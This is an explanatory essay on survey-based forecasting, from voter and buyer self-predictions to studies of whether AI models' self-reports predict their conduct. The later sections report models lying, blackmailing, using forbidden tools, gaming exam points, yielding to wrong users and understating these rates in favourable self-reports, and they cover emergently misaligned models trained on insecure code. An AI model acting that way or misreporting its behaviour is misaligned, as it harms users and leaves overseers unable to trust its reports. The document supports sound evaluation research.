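Epley and Dunning's last two studies suggest that this is partly because people use base rates fairly readily when they predict what others will do, but are unwilling to use them to predict their own behaviour. Dunning adds that people think of others as subject to temptation and social pressure, but of themselves as free to do what they intend.

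In a later experiment that he describes, students read about a research assistant who spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and predicted whether they would help pick them up. They put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72 per cent of other students to help when alone and 50 per cent in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50 per cent helped when alone and 23 per cent in a group. The students predicted most of the effect of being in a group for other people but not for themselves, and they still expected far too many others to help.

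All of these acts make people look good, which gives them a reason to overrate themselves. Juster's households understated their chances of buying a car, so asking about others would not necessarily improve a car forecast. We would also need separate evidence to know whether a generic-agent question, which asks an AI system what capable AI agents in general would do, helps forecast that system's behaviour.

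Self-predictions may be too high overall, and in one of the voting studies they were also hardly better than peers' predictions at separating voters from non-voters. People's predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted, compared with 0.48 for predictions by peers who had seen only five pieces of information about each person's view of the election. But those peers were judging particular people, whereas a student who predicts that 56 per cent of her peers will buy a daffodil doesn't tell the charity which ones will.

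### Asking who will win

Election pollsters can ask people which candidate they expect to win instead of how they intend to vote. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared the two questions using surveys that put both to the same people about a month before American presidential elections. The surveys covered 345 state contests between 1952 and 2008, with an average of only 38 respondents in each.

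The candidate most respondents expected to carry the state did so in 279 contests (81 per cent), while the candidate most respondents intended to vote for won 239 (69 per cent). These were different candidates in 76 contests, and the expected winner won about three quarters of those.

To forecast a vote share, the pollster has to convert the answers, because a candidate whom two thirds of people expect to win will rarely get two thirds of the vote. Rothschild and Wolfers assume that each respondent has a rough estimate of the candidate's share and names whoever is above 50 per cent in it. From how often people picked the winner at each margin, they calculate that these estimates have a typical error of 15 percentage points. This gives

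Forecast share = 50% + 15% × z

where z is the point on a standard normal curve that has the proportion expecting the candidate to win below it. For two thirds, z is 0.43, so the forecast is 56.5 per cent.

These forecasts had a typical error of 8.9 points, compared with 15.1 for taking voting intentions at face value. Much of that gap came from the tiny samples, which often produced lopsided results by chance. When Rothschild and Wolfers adjusted both kinds of forecast towards the average result, with larger adjustments for smaller samples, the errors fell to 6.0 and 7.6 points respectively. But they had fitted these adjustments to the same elections. In 2008, which they held back as a test, the errors were 8.5 and 9.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

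### How much one answer can carry

A person asked how she will vote reports only her own intention. If asked who will win, she may also draw on what she knows about her family, colleagues and neighbours.

In a close race, the result in a random sample of n voters has a typical error of 50/√n points. This matches the 15-point error when n is about 11, so one person's answer about who will win is as informative as the voting intentions of about eleven randomly chosen people.

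Friends tend to vote alike, so Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that a respondent would need to know the intentions of about twenty people in her social circle to forecast as well as she could from eleven strangers. This seems optimistic, because they also found that slightly less than half of the variation in votes was common to people's social circles. By the usual formula for clustered samples, twenty people this similar provide only about as much information as two strangers, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.45) = 2.1. Respondents may make up the difference by allowing for their friends' known leanings or by using other information, such as past results and the news.

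If everyone relies on the same news, a thousand answers may contain little more information than one. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated from the disagreement among respondents that only about 14 per cent of the variance in respondents' errors was common to everyone in a contest. Even that much shared error limits how accurate a large sample can be. The table uses their estimates to compare the typical error of the two questions, in points of vote share.

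| Respondents | Own vote | Who will win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15 |
| 10 | 16 | 7.1 |
| 38 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Both questions would do worse in practice than these figures suggest. The first column of errors assumes a perfectly random sample whose members all vote as they said they would, and real polls have larger errors. The second assumes that the pollster learns each person's estimate, not just who they think will win. Asking who will win should still help most when the sample is small.

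Rothschild and Wolfers also collected other polls, most with around 1,000 respondents. In the last 90 days before an election, expectations correctly predicted the winner in 83 per cent of 338 polls, and voting intentions did so in 76 per cent. Without the 36 polls from three Australian elections, the figures are about 83 and 80 per cent. More than 180 days before an election, expectations were right in 48 per cent of polls and intentions in 63 per cent, possibly because few people yet knew how their friends would vote.

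### Asking about social circles

Pollsters can also ask directly about the people a respondent knows. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, asked people to think of the adults they had been in touch with in the past month. Respondents estimated what percentage of these contacts would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. The surveys also asked about respondents' own intentions.

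The table shows the results for two American polls in 2016, run by the research firm GfK and the University of Southern California (USC), and for both rounds of the 2017 French presidential election. Errors are in percentage points, and the lead is the gap between the two main candidates.

| Poll | Average error per candidate: own vote | Average error per candidate: social circle | Error in the lead: own vote | Error in the lead: social circle |
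|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, GfK | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| US, USC | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| France, first round | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| France, second round | 4.2 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 3.9 |

In the United States, the social-circle question lowered the average error per candidate, though barely in the USC poll, largely because it gave better estimates for the minor candidates. In the GfK poll, 10.6 per cent of respondents intended to vote for a minor candidate, respondents expected 6.1 per cent of their contacts to do so, and 5.7 per cent of voters did. But the social-circle question gave worse estimates of Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump than asking people about their own vote.

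Respondents also overstated turnout less when asked about others. In the first round in France, 90 per cent said they would vote, but they expected only 75 per cent of their contacts to, and turnout was 76 per cent. In the American polls, the estimates for contacts were still about 20 points too high.

Galesic and colleagues give several reasons why the question might work. People may admit that their friends support an unpopular candidate even when they won't admit their own support. Some of those friends would never have answered a poll themselves. The answers also vary less between samples. In the GfK poll, the standard error of Clinton's share was 0.78 points with the social-circle question and 1.22 with the usual one. Matching that reduction with the usual question would take about two and a half times as many respondents. The gain is useful, but much smaller than if each answer counted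 as eleven respondents, and it doesn't correct bias in who takes the survey.

The state forecasts look more impressive. GfK's social-circle answers correctly predicted the winner in nine of eleven swing states, while its voting intentions did so in five. In the USC poll, the figures were eight and seven. Averages of ordinary state polls were right in six. But with only 27 or 44 respondents per state, several of these results could be due to luck. USC's social-circle answers also overstated Trump's national position by six points, which would have made them more likely to be right in states he won unexpectedly.

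Later evidence is mostly favourable. *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* (Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) extended the finding to multi-party elections. In the 2020 American election, according to Galesic, questions about social circles and expected state winners produced lower average errors across states than the usual question. But the responses also indicated that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College, which he lost.

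### False consensus and borrowed polls

People tend to think that others share their preferences, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Delavande and Manski (2012), in *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, asked members of the American Life Panel for the percent chance that each candidate would win in the 2008 presidential election and several state elections in 2010. Estimates from committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. The gap was similar for men and women, for black and white respondents, and at different levels of education. *Voters overrate favorite candidates* (2012), a summary from Northwestern University, adds that when people changed their preferred candidate, their expectations shifted too.

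This can be rational. Delavande and Manski's working paper (2011) cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that one's own preference is evidence about other people's. Suppose a voter knows the preferences of ten other people, who are evenly split between two candidates. If she counts herself as an eleventh and has nothing else to go on, she should give her own candidate a 62 per cent chance of winning. A supporter of the other candidate with the same knowledge should give her candidate a 38 per cent chance, so their estimates differ by about 25 points.

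But these voters also had information from polls, which the media had reported widely. If both voters had seen a reliable poll of 1,000 people, evenly split, their own votes should have moved their forecasts only about 2.5 points apart. Past polling errors justify some distrust of polls, but a gap ten times that size suggests that people gave their own preferences too much weight.

Because of false consensus, the mix of respondents still affects the forecast, though much less than with the usual question about voting intention. In Rothschild and Wolfers's data, 69 per cent of people who intended to vote Democratic expected the Democrat to carry their state, compared with 27 per cent of those who intended to vote Republican. If the electorate is evenly split but the sample is 60 per cent Democratic, the share who say they will vote Democratic is ten points too high. The share who expect a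 Democratic win is only about four points higher than in a balanced sample, which adds 1.6 points to the forecast Democratic vote after conversion.

People's expectations may also reflect published polls. In 2016, USC's respondents gave Clinton a 53 per cent chance of winning and Trump 43 per cent, possibly because the media were forecasting a comfortable Clinton win. If a pollster averages such answers with the polls that people have read about, she counts any error in those polls twice. Social-circle questions reduce this risk because the media don't report how a respondent's friends and family will vote.

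### When to ask about others

Questions about others are most useful for forecasting a total from a small or unbalanced sample, or when people have a reason to flatter themselves and the forecaster has no past outcomes with which to correct their answers. A forecaster who has past outcomes can use a conversion table to correct people's answers about themselves, which removes much of the advantage of asking about others.

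People's answers about themselves are still better than their answers about others for predicting what each person will do. Galesic and colleagues followed 1,263 members of the USC panel through the election and used both kinds of answer to predict their votes. A 50-point difference in a person's stated chance of voting for Trump changed the predicted chance by about 45 points, while the same difference in the share of their contacts supporting him changed it by 7 or 8. The answers about contacts also helped identify people who might change their minds, because those who disagreed with their contacts were less likely to vote as they had said.

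Rothschild and Wolfers suggest that similar questions about purchases might help market researchers, but they did not test this. Voters often talk about politics, but a household whose car is about to fail may not have told anyone. Dunning and the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) both note that people know their own private thoughts and feelings better than others do. A household's plan to buy a car may be just as hidden from its neighbours.

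## What AI systems' statements reveal about their conduct

Developers can ask a language model what it would do in a given situation, much as surveys ask car buyers and voters what they intend to do. They can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations that will arise in use, and tests of long tasks with tools are especially expensive. If a model's answers accurately predicted how often it would lie to a customer or break a rule, developers could use those answers for situations they cannot test.

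Models also have an advantage as respondents, because a researcher can check a single model's stated probability. A household that gives itself a 30 per cent chance of buying a car either buys one or doesn't, so nobody can check that single answer. But a researcher can put a model into the same situation 50 times, with no memory of the earlier runs, count how often it acts, and compare that rate with the model's self-report of how often it would act.

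### From a statement to a score

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes this comparison for nine kinds of behaviour. One of them is giving in to a user who is wrong. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on a subject such as law, and after each answer the user insists on a different option. The measured rate is the share of its correct answers that the model abandons. For the self-report, the researchers describe the situation to the model without showing the questions and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

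They repeat this for each subject and calculate the correlation between the stated and measured rates. Suppose a model gives in 10 per cent of the time on history, 30 per cent on physics and 50 per cent on law. Self-reports of 0, 10 and 20 per cent would rise in step with the measured rates, giving a correlation of 1, but would have a signed bias of −20 points. Self-reports of 50, 30 and 10 per cent would have no signed bias and a correlation of −1. If the model answers 0 every time, the correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar count it as zero, since such answers don't help tell risky situations from safe ones.

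Even a perfect predictor would get a correlation below 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. If a model's true rate is 30 per cent, a test of 20 questions will typically miss it by about 10 points. If the true rates also differ between subjects by about 10 points, half the variation in the measured rates is noise, so someone who knew every true rate would still get a correlation of only about 0.7. The researchers estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, by simulation for each combination of model and behaviour, and left out combinations where it was below about 0.7.

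### Nine behaviours and twelve model entries

The study covered six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models, which are among the most capable their makers offer: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It included each frontier model twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, making twelve entries from nine models.

Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting the measured rates:

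- Four give the model only a description of the situation. They ask for its own rate, for the rate of AI agents in general, which of two values it would put first, or in which of two situations it would be more likely to act.
- Three use a record of how the model behaved in other situations, read either by the model itself or by another model.
- Four show the exact test items to the model or to other models.
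- Two run the model on new scenarios that another model has written.
- Two never consult the model. They average either the other models' measured rates or their self-reports.

The researchers chose the settings for each method using one part of the data and wrote down their expectations before scoring the rest. Nine of the thirteen expectations held, one held partly and three failed. The table shows the correlations for four of the methods.

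| Behaviour | Self-report from a description | Own rate, exact items shown | AI agents in general, exact items shown | Average behaviour of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Answers exam questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Picks a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
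| Treats applicants differently by age, sex or race | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Breaks an airline's policy for a customer | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Hands the customer over to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Lies under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
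| Average | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

Self-reports based on a description were almost useless for predicting when a model would act. Many didn't vary at all. On the forbidden-tool test, every model answered zero for practically every situation. The answers were also stable when the researchers repeated the questions, so random variation can't explain the result.

Showing the model the exact items raised the correlation to +0.24, still less than a third of what the noise ceilings allow. For five of the behaviours, the items contained everything that defined the test. For the other four, which involve tools or longer scenarios, they contained only the starting point, so a poor prediction may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee a long exchange.

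Testing the model on similar scenarios was no better on average than asking it how it would behave. The average correlation was only +0.14, although this was the best method for predicting blackmail, leaking and letting someone die, at +0.56. The invented scenarios often failed to recreate whatever led the model to act in the original test.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

A correlation of +0.24 might come from self-knowledge or from a general idea of how AI systems behave. To separate the two, Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the same items but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Answers to this generic question correlated with each model's own behaviour at +0.28. The difference could be due to chance, and its 95 per cent interval allows an advantage of at most 0.03 from asking the model about itself. Most of the generic question's small lead comes from the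 forbidden-tool test, without which both methods average about 0.26.

The researchers also compared each model's self-predictions with every other model's behaviour. The predictions matched the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25, so a model's description of itself fit other models about as well as it fit that model. The average of the other models' self-predictions matched a model's behaviour better, at +0.35. This comparison slightly favours the average, because averaging many answers removes some of their noise, as it does with polls.

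Records of past behaviour gave a similar result. When models were given their own measured rates in other situations, their predictions reached +0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same records. When each of the six smaller models was given the records of all six, it predicted the other models' behaviour (+0.25) as well as its own (+0.24), so the useful information came from the records and not from a model's private access to itself. Human peers who knew only a few facts about a voter also predicted her turnout nearly as well as she did, but people's own answers were informative without such a record.

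The best predictor, at +0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models. A developer can use it only if someone has already tested other models in the same situations. It also works only where models behave alike, which Blandfort and Pawar measure with

Model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56 per cent. It was about 4 per cent for exam questions, where the same subjects are hard for every model, and about 97 per cent for breaking airline policy.

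The models' failure to show self-knowledge about exam questions is therefore weak evidence that they lack it, because there was hardly anything model-specific to know. The airline test should be more informative. Models did slightly better there when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general, but with only seven situations per model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

After the researchers controlled for the other models' average, self-reports from a description added no detectable information. Predictions based on the exact items added a little, with a partial correlation of +0.12, mainly for giving in to users and for treating applicants differently. This might reflect slight self-knowledge, or it might come from something in the items that the other models' average missed.

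Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four tests used for this comparison, the frontier models' self-reports had correlations only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement.

### The favourable bias

Self-reports from a description were also too low, by an average of 19 percentage points (a signed bias of −0.19). Part of this bias comes from asking models about themselves. For the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The table shows the signed bias of both answers in percentage points, with the differences rounded separately.

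| Behaviour | About itself | About AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Picks a wrong answer that earns more points | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaks an airline's policy for a customer | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Uses a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lies under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die | −33 | −17 | −17 |

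For exam questions, where a high rate is good, the shift reversed, and models rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general. Models therefore rate themselves more favourably, rather than just giving themselves lower numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

Asking about AI agents in general reduces the average bias but doesn't make the individual predictions more accurate. Across the nine behaviours, the generic answers missed the measured rate by an average of 27 points when models saw only a description, compared with 25 for self-reports. When models saw the exact items, the average errors were 24 and 23 points. The generic answers have less average bias partly because their overestimates and underestimates cancel out. On picking wrong answers for points, the self-reports were nearly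 right on average, while the generic answers were 31 points too high.

The bias figures also leave out nine combinations in which the model did not do the harmful thing in any test situation, because there was no variation to predict. A self-report of "never" would have been correct in all nine. Counting them as correct answers would reduce the average bias only from −19 to about −17 points.

### Training a model on its own record

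If models lack knowledge of their own behaviour, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, or trained them further on chosen examples. In each example, they showed the model several questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes, and gave the figure from its own record as the correct reply.

The models were then tested on kinds of questions left out of the training. They had to predict their own tendency to say yes whatever the question, much like the tendency Sun and Morwitz estimated for car buyers. All four improved. The correlation between predicted and actual tendencies rose from −0.17 to +0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from +0.76 to +0.95 for Gemma.

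But the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. After training, the predictions of one model, Qwen, matched its earlier behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's self-reports partly describe how it behaved before training. Their figures for Llama, whose behaviour changed most, don't fit this conclusion well, since its predictions matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its earlier behaviour (0.74). In either case, a researcher has to measure the behaviour again after training to know how accurate the self-reports are.

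Self-reports about treating applicants differently became more accurate for all four models, but for three of them this was partly because training had made their behaviour more typical of AI models. The four models' self-reports about other behaviours did not consistently improve.

### Everyday habits, altruism and advice

Most of these behaviours are embarrassing or harmful, which may discourage accurate answers. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at how AI agents carry out ordinary tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers ran 18 models three times on each of 86 tasks and classified 23 habits, including when a model asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. They then gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options shuffled.

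The answer a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour for 50.9 per cent of habits, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. Agreement ranged from 8 of the 23 habits for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A lack of settled habits doesn't seem to explain the mismatches. When Song and colleagues built two profiles of each model from separate halves of the tasks, they could match a model's two profiles to each other about 90 per cent of the time.

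However, models share many habits, so one that described a typical AI assistant would also do better than random guessing. Song and colleagues didn't compare the self-reports with such a description, so it is unclear how much of the 50.9 per cent match comes from knowledge of the particular model. Scoring self-reports only against the most common behaviour also discards information. A model that asks questions in 51 per cent of tasks counts as wrong if it reports that it usually doesn't, although it is almost right.

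*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared stated and actual altruism in 24 models. The models rated their agreement with 15 statements about their own altruism on a scale from 1 to 7. They then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, such as whether a friend should spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5 per cent altruism, but they chose the generous option 65.6 per cent of the time. For 18 of the 24 models, the self-rating exceeded the share of generous choices by more than 5 percentage points.

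The size of that gap depends on how Andric converted the ratings. He rescaled the 1-to-7 ratings to run from 0 to 100 per cent, which turned the average of 5.65 into 77.5 per cent. But a self-rating of 5.65 isn't a prediction that the model will make the generous choice 77.5 per cent of the time, just as a shopper's answer of "probably will buy" isn't an estimate of a 75 per cent chance. The models were also advising a friend, so their choices don't directly show what they would do themselves.

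The correlation between claims and choices, which avoids the problem of scale, was 0.36 across the 24 models, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.66. Models that claim to be more altruistic may also make more generous choices, but the sample was too small to establish this.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched statements to behaviour more closely. They rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as claims about the advice a model gives. From each claim they created scenarios in which a user faces two options, one consistent with the claim and one opposed to it. Three people checked each scenario, and ten others chose the option they preferred.

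The comparison with self-reports used only scenarios in which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, so that models weren't just giving the obviously correct advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it than other models.

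A model can generally favour thinking before acting and still recommend acting quickly in difficult cases that researchers have written to be evenly balanced, so the result for impulsiveness is less contradictory than it sounds. Taubenfeld and colleagues also told the models to commit to one option, so the results don't cover the hedged advice that models often give otherwise. The self-reports' failure to rank the models correctly is stronger evidence against them, because all the models faced the same scenarios.

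### Preferences that do not act as incentives

Some researchers ask models what they prefer instead of what they would do, and infer goals from consistent answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models to do better work. They gave seven models many choices between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries or adopting different policies, and used the answers to estimate each model's ranking of the outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, so the preferences were highly consistent.

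The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which version of the prompt each came from.

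| Difference between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against an unpreferred one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference, and the 95 per cent interval, from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, rules out a large one. The other comparisons show that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. Some of the effect of asking for effort may come from length, since the models wrote longer texts when asked for effort and the judges tended to favour longer texts.

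Harmful outcomes did make the work worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The researchers had chosen harmful outcomes that developers would probably have trained any model to avoid. As in the generic-agent comparison, the predictable part of the behaviour was common to AI models rather than specific to one model's stated preferences.

This experiment shows that a forecaster can't predict from the models' preferences alone whether they will work harder for an outcome they prefer. It doesn't show that the models predicted their own behaviour badly, because nobody asked them whether they would work harder.

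A model's preferences may better predict behaviour that closely resembles the original choice. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone which charity to support is close to choosing between two charities in a questionnaire, while writing a better essay to benefit a charity requires the preference to influence a quite different activity.

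### When self-reports do track behaviour

The most favourable evidence comes from models that researchers had deliberately made harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained copies of three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They then trained the harmful models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. Including the three originals, this gave fifteen models.

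Vaugrante and colleagues measured harmfulness by giving each model 320 provocative prompts, generating ten replies to each, and scoring the most harmful reply. They measured intentions by asking the models what they would prefer in hypothetical situations, such as whether to avoid harm or accept it when it served their goals. Stated harmful intentions and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90, so the two measures ranked the fifteen models in nearly the same order. The models' direct ratings of their own character, such as good or evil, correlated with harmfulness at 0.79.

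The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Models | Measured harmfulness | Stated harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Then retrained on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Then retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The stated intentions clearly identified the worst models, even though nobody had shown the models examples of their own harmful replies. But retraining reduced stated harmful intentions much more than it reduced harm. The models retrained on correct trivia answers were slightly more harmful than those trained on insecure code, yet they stated harmful intentions about half as often. The gap was largest in the two smaller model sizes. A developer who used the statements to check whether retraining had worked would have been too optimistic.

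A correlation of 0.90 can coexist with the +0.04 in *Strangers to Themselves* because the two studies compare different things. Suppose three models break a rule in 10, 40 and 75 per cent of cases on average, and each model's rate varies by 10 points either way depending on the situation. If the models report 0, 30 and 60 per cent for every situation, their answers would rank the three models correctly but would not show when any one of them is more likely to break the rule.

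Vaugrante and colleagues compared models that they had trained to behave very differently from one another. Blandfort and Pawar calculated a separate correlation for each model across situations, and these situations usually differed less than a harmful model differs from a harmless one. Large differences are easier to detect with an imprecise measure. The weaker results for altruism and advice also came from comparisons between models, but those models had all had ordinary commercial training and behaved more alike on average. The usefulness of a self-report therefore depends on whether a developer wants to detect a badly damaged model, choose between two ordinary ones, or find out when a particular model will fail.

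Models can also describe some specific features of their behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky decisions could later describe that tendency, although the training examples never mentioned it. Here too, the researchers had deliberately created the tendency.

Models' predictions about a single reply are also promising. Using a method from Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar showed models a prompt and asked them to predict a feature of their own reply, such as its second word. Without special training, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised Llama's accuracy from 46 to 74 per cent, but hardly improved its self-reports about behaviour across situations, where the average correlation rose from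 +0.18 to +0.19. A model may be able to work out what it is about to write but not how often it behaves a certain way over hundreds of conversations.

### How the form of the answer changes the match

How closely statements appear to match behaviour also depends on which answers researchers allow. When Andric first ran his altruism test, he gave a few models a selfish, a generous and a balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. He removed that option for the main study, and the share of generous choices then ranged from 48 to 85 per cent.

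A forced choice records a slight preference and a strong one in the same way, as do the yes-or-no answers that Manski criticised. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined in *Mind the Gap* how this affects comparisons between the values models state and the choices they make in scenarios. Stated values matched forced choices better when models could give neutral answers to the questions about values. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, they chose neutrality so often that the match largely disappeared.

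The measured agreement between a model's stated values and its choices can depend on whether it is allowed to answer neutrally, even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose a model has a clear preference in six of ten comparisons, which it always follows, and no preference in the other four. If it must always choose, its choices will match its statements in all six clear cases and, by chance, in about two of the others, for an agreement of about 80 per cent. If it can answer neutrally when stating its values, the four unclear cases are excluded and agreement rises to 100 per cent. If it then also stays neutral in nine of the ten scenarios, at most one case remains to compare. High agreement after neutral answers are excluded doesn't show what the model will do in the excluded cases.

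Asking models to compare situations improved their predictions in some tests. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models in which of two situations they would be more likely to act, the correlation averaged +0.22, compared with +0.04 when models stated a rate. The improvement was clear for forbidden tools, where models had answered zero to almost every direct question. Comparisons can show which situation is riskier, but not how often the model will act in either.

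Describing the behaviour more precisely sometimes made the answers worse. On the test with misleading exam points, one Gemini model estimated its rate at 75 per cent on average when the question was vague, but at zero when the question specified that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer to gain points. Explaining the test procedure improved only predictions of exam accuracy, where there was no bad behaviour to admit.

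Blandfort and Pawar also borrowed a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. They give the model a list of behaviours and ask only how many it would do, not which ones. Comparing its answers to lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate for that item. In trials on four behaviours, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates. With slang wording and an assurance that models do this all the time, the correlation was about 0.47 for one model on forbidden tools. The other models gave more zeros or answers unrelated to their behaviour.

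## Applying the survey procedure to an AI system

A developer about to release a coding agent wants to know how often it will try a password that nobody gave it. She can't recreate every customer's computer system, so for some situations she has only the agent's own estimate, which is probably too low. A car forecaster with a biased survey would compare what earlier respondents said they would buy with what they bought, and the developer can likewise compare earlier models' estimates with how those models behaved.

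### From a definition to a conversion table

The researcher first has to define the act and the situation in terms she can check against the logs. For example, she might count every run in which the agent tries another person's password, whether or not the login works, during a task it can't finish with its own access. The survey question has to use the same definition, or part of the gap between what the agent says it would do and what it does will come from the wording.

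Most models would probably answer no to a yes-or-no question, so the developer should ask for a number, such as how many times in 100 runs the agent would try the password. When a developer can only ask the model, Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing it the exact test items and asking about AI agents in general, to reduce the favourable bias. She can ask the earlier models both about themselves and about agents in general, and keep whichever version forecast their behaviour better.

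Asking an agent what it will do may change what it does, as surveys changed what panel members bought. If the model has no memory between conversations, the developer can avoid this effect by asking the question in one set of conversations and measuring behaviour in another set where the question never appears. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the developer can start each run from a fresh copy.

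She then runs each earlier model many times. If a model tries the password in 24 per cent of 100 runs of one situation, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, but it applies only to that situation. If she can do 2,000 runs per model, she will usually learn more from running 100 situations 20 times each than from running 20 situations 100 times each.

The simplest conversion table adds the average gap between stated and measured rates to every answer. This fails near the ends of the scale, where adding 19 points to a stated 90 per cent gives 109 per cent, so with enough data she would do better to fit a logistic regression. If all the earlier models gave nearly the same answer, the table has only one row, and a new model that gives that answer gets their average measured rate as its forecast. The new model's answer then adds no information to the forecast, as would have happened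 on the forbidden-tool test, where nearly every answer was zero.

To test the table, the forecaster has to leave out whole models as well as situations. If she leaves out only situations, the table is fitted with information about how much each model understates its behaviour, which she won't have for a new model. The most realistic test is to fit the table to the older models and forecast the latest one's behaviour. She should compare the error with that of two forecasts made without the statements, one using the earlier models' average rate and the other using the rate of the latest model's immediate predecessor.

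### Ten earlier models

In an invented example, ten earlier models understated how often they would try the password by 19 percentage points on average. The gap varied between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them understated by between 9 and 29. A new model states 5 per cent. The corrected forecast is 5 + 19 = 24 per cent, and its 95 per cent prediction interval is

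24 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of 10 points, n is the number of earlier models, and t is 2.26, the multiplier for a sample of ten. The 1 under the root is there because the new model's gap may differ from the average gap, and the 1/n is there because the average is uncertain. The result is 24 ± 23.7, or about 0 to 48 per cent.

The developer might hope to narrow this by asking the new model repeatedly and averaging its answers. Suppose those answers vary by 5 points from one conversation to the next.

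| Answers from the new model | Error in the average answer | Total typical error | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 11.6 points | 0–50% |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 10.6 points | 0–48% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 10.5 points | 0–48% |

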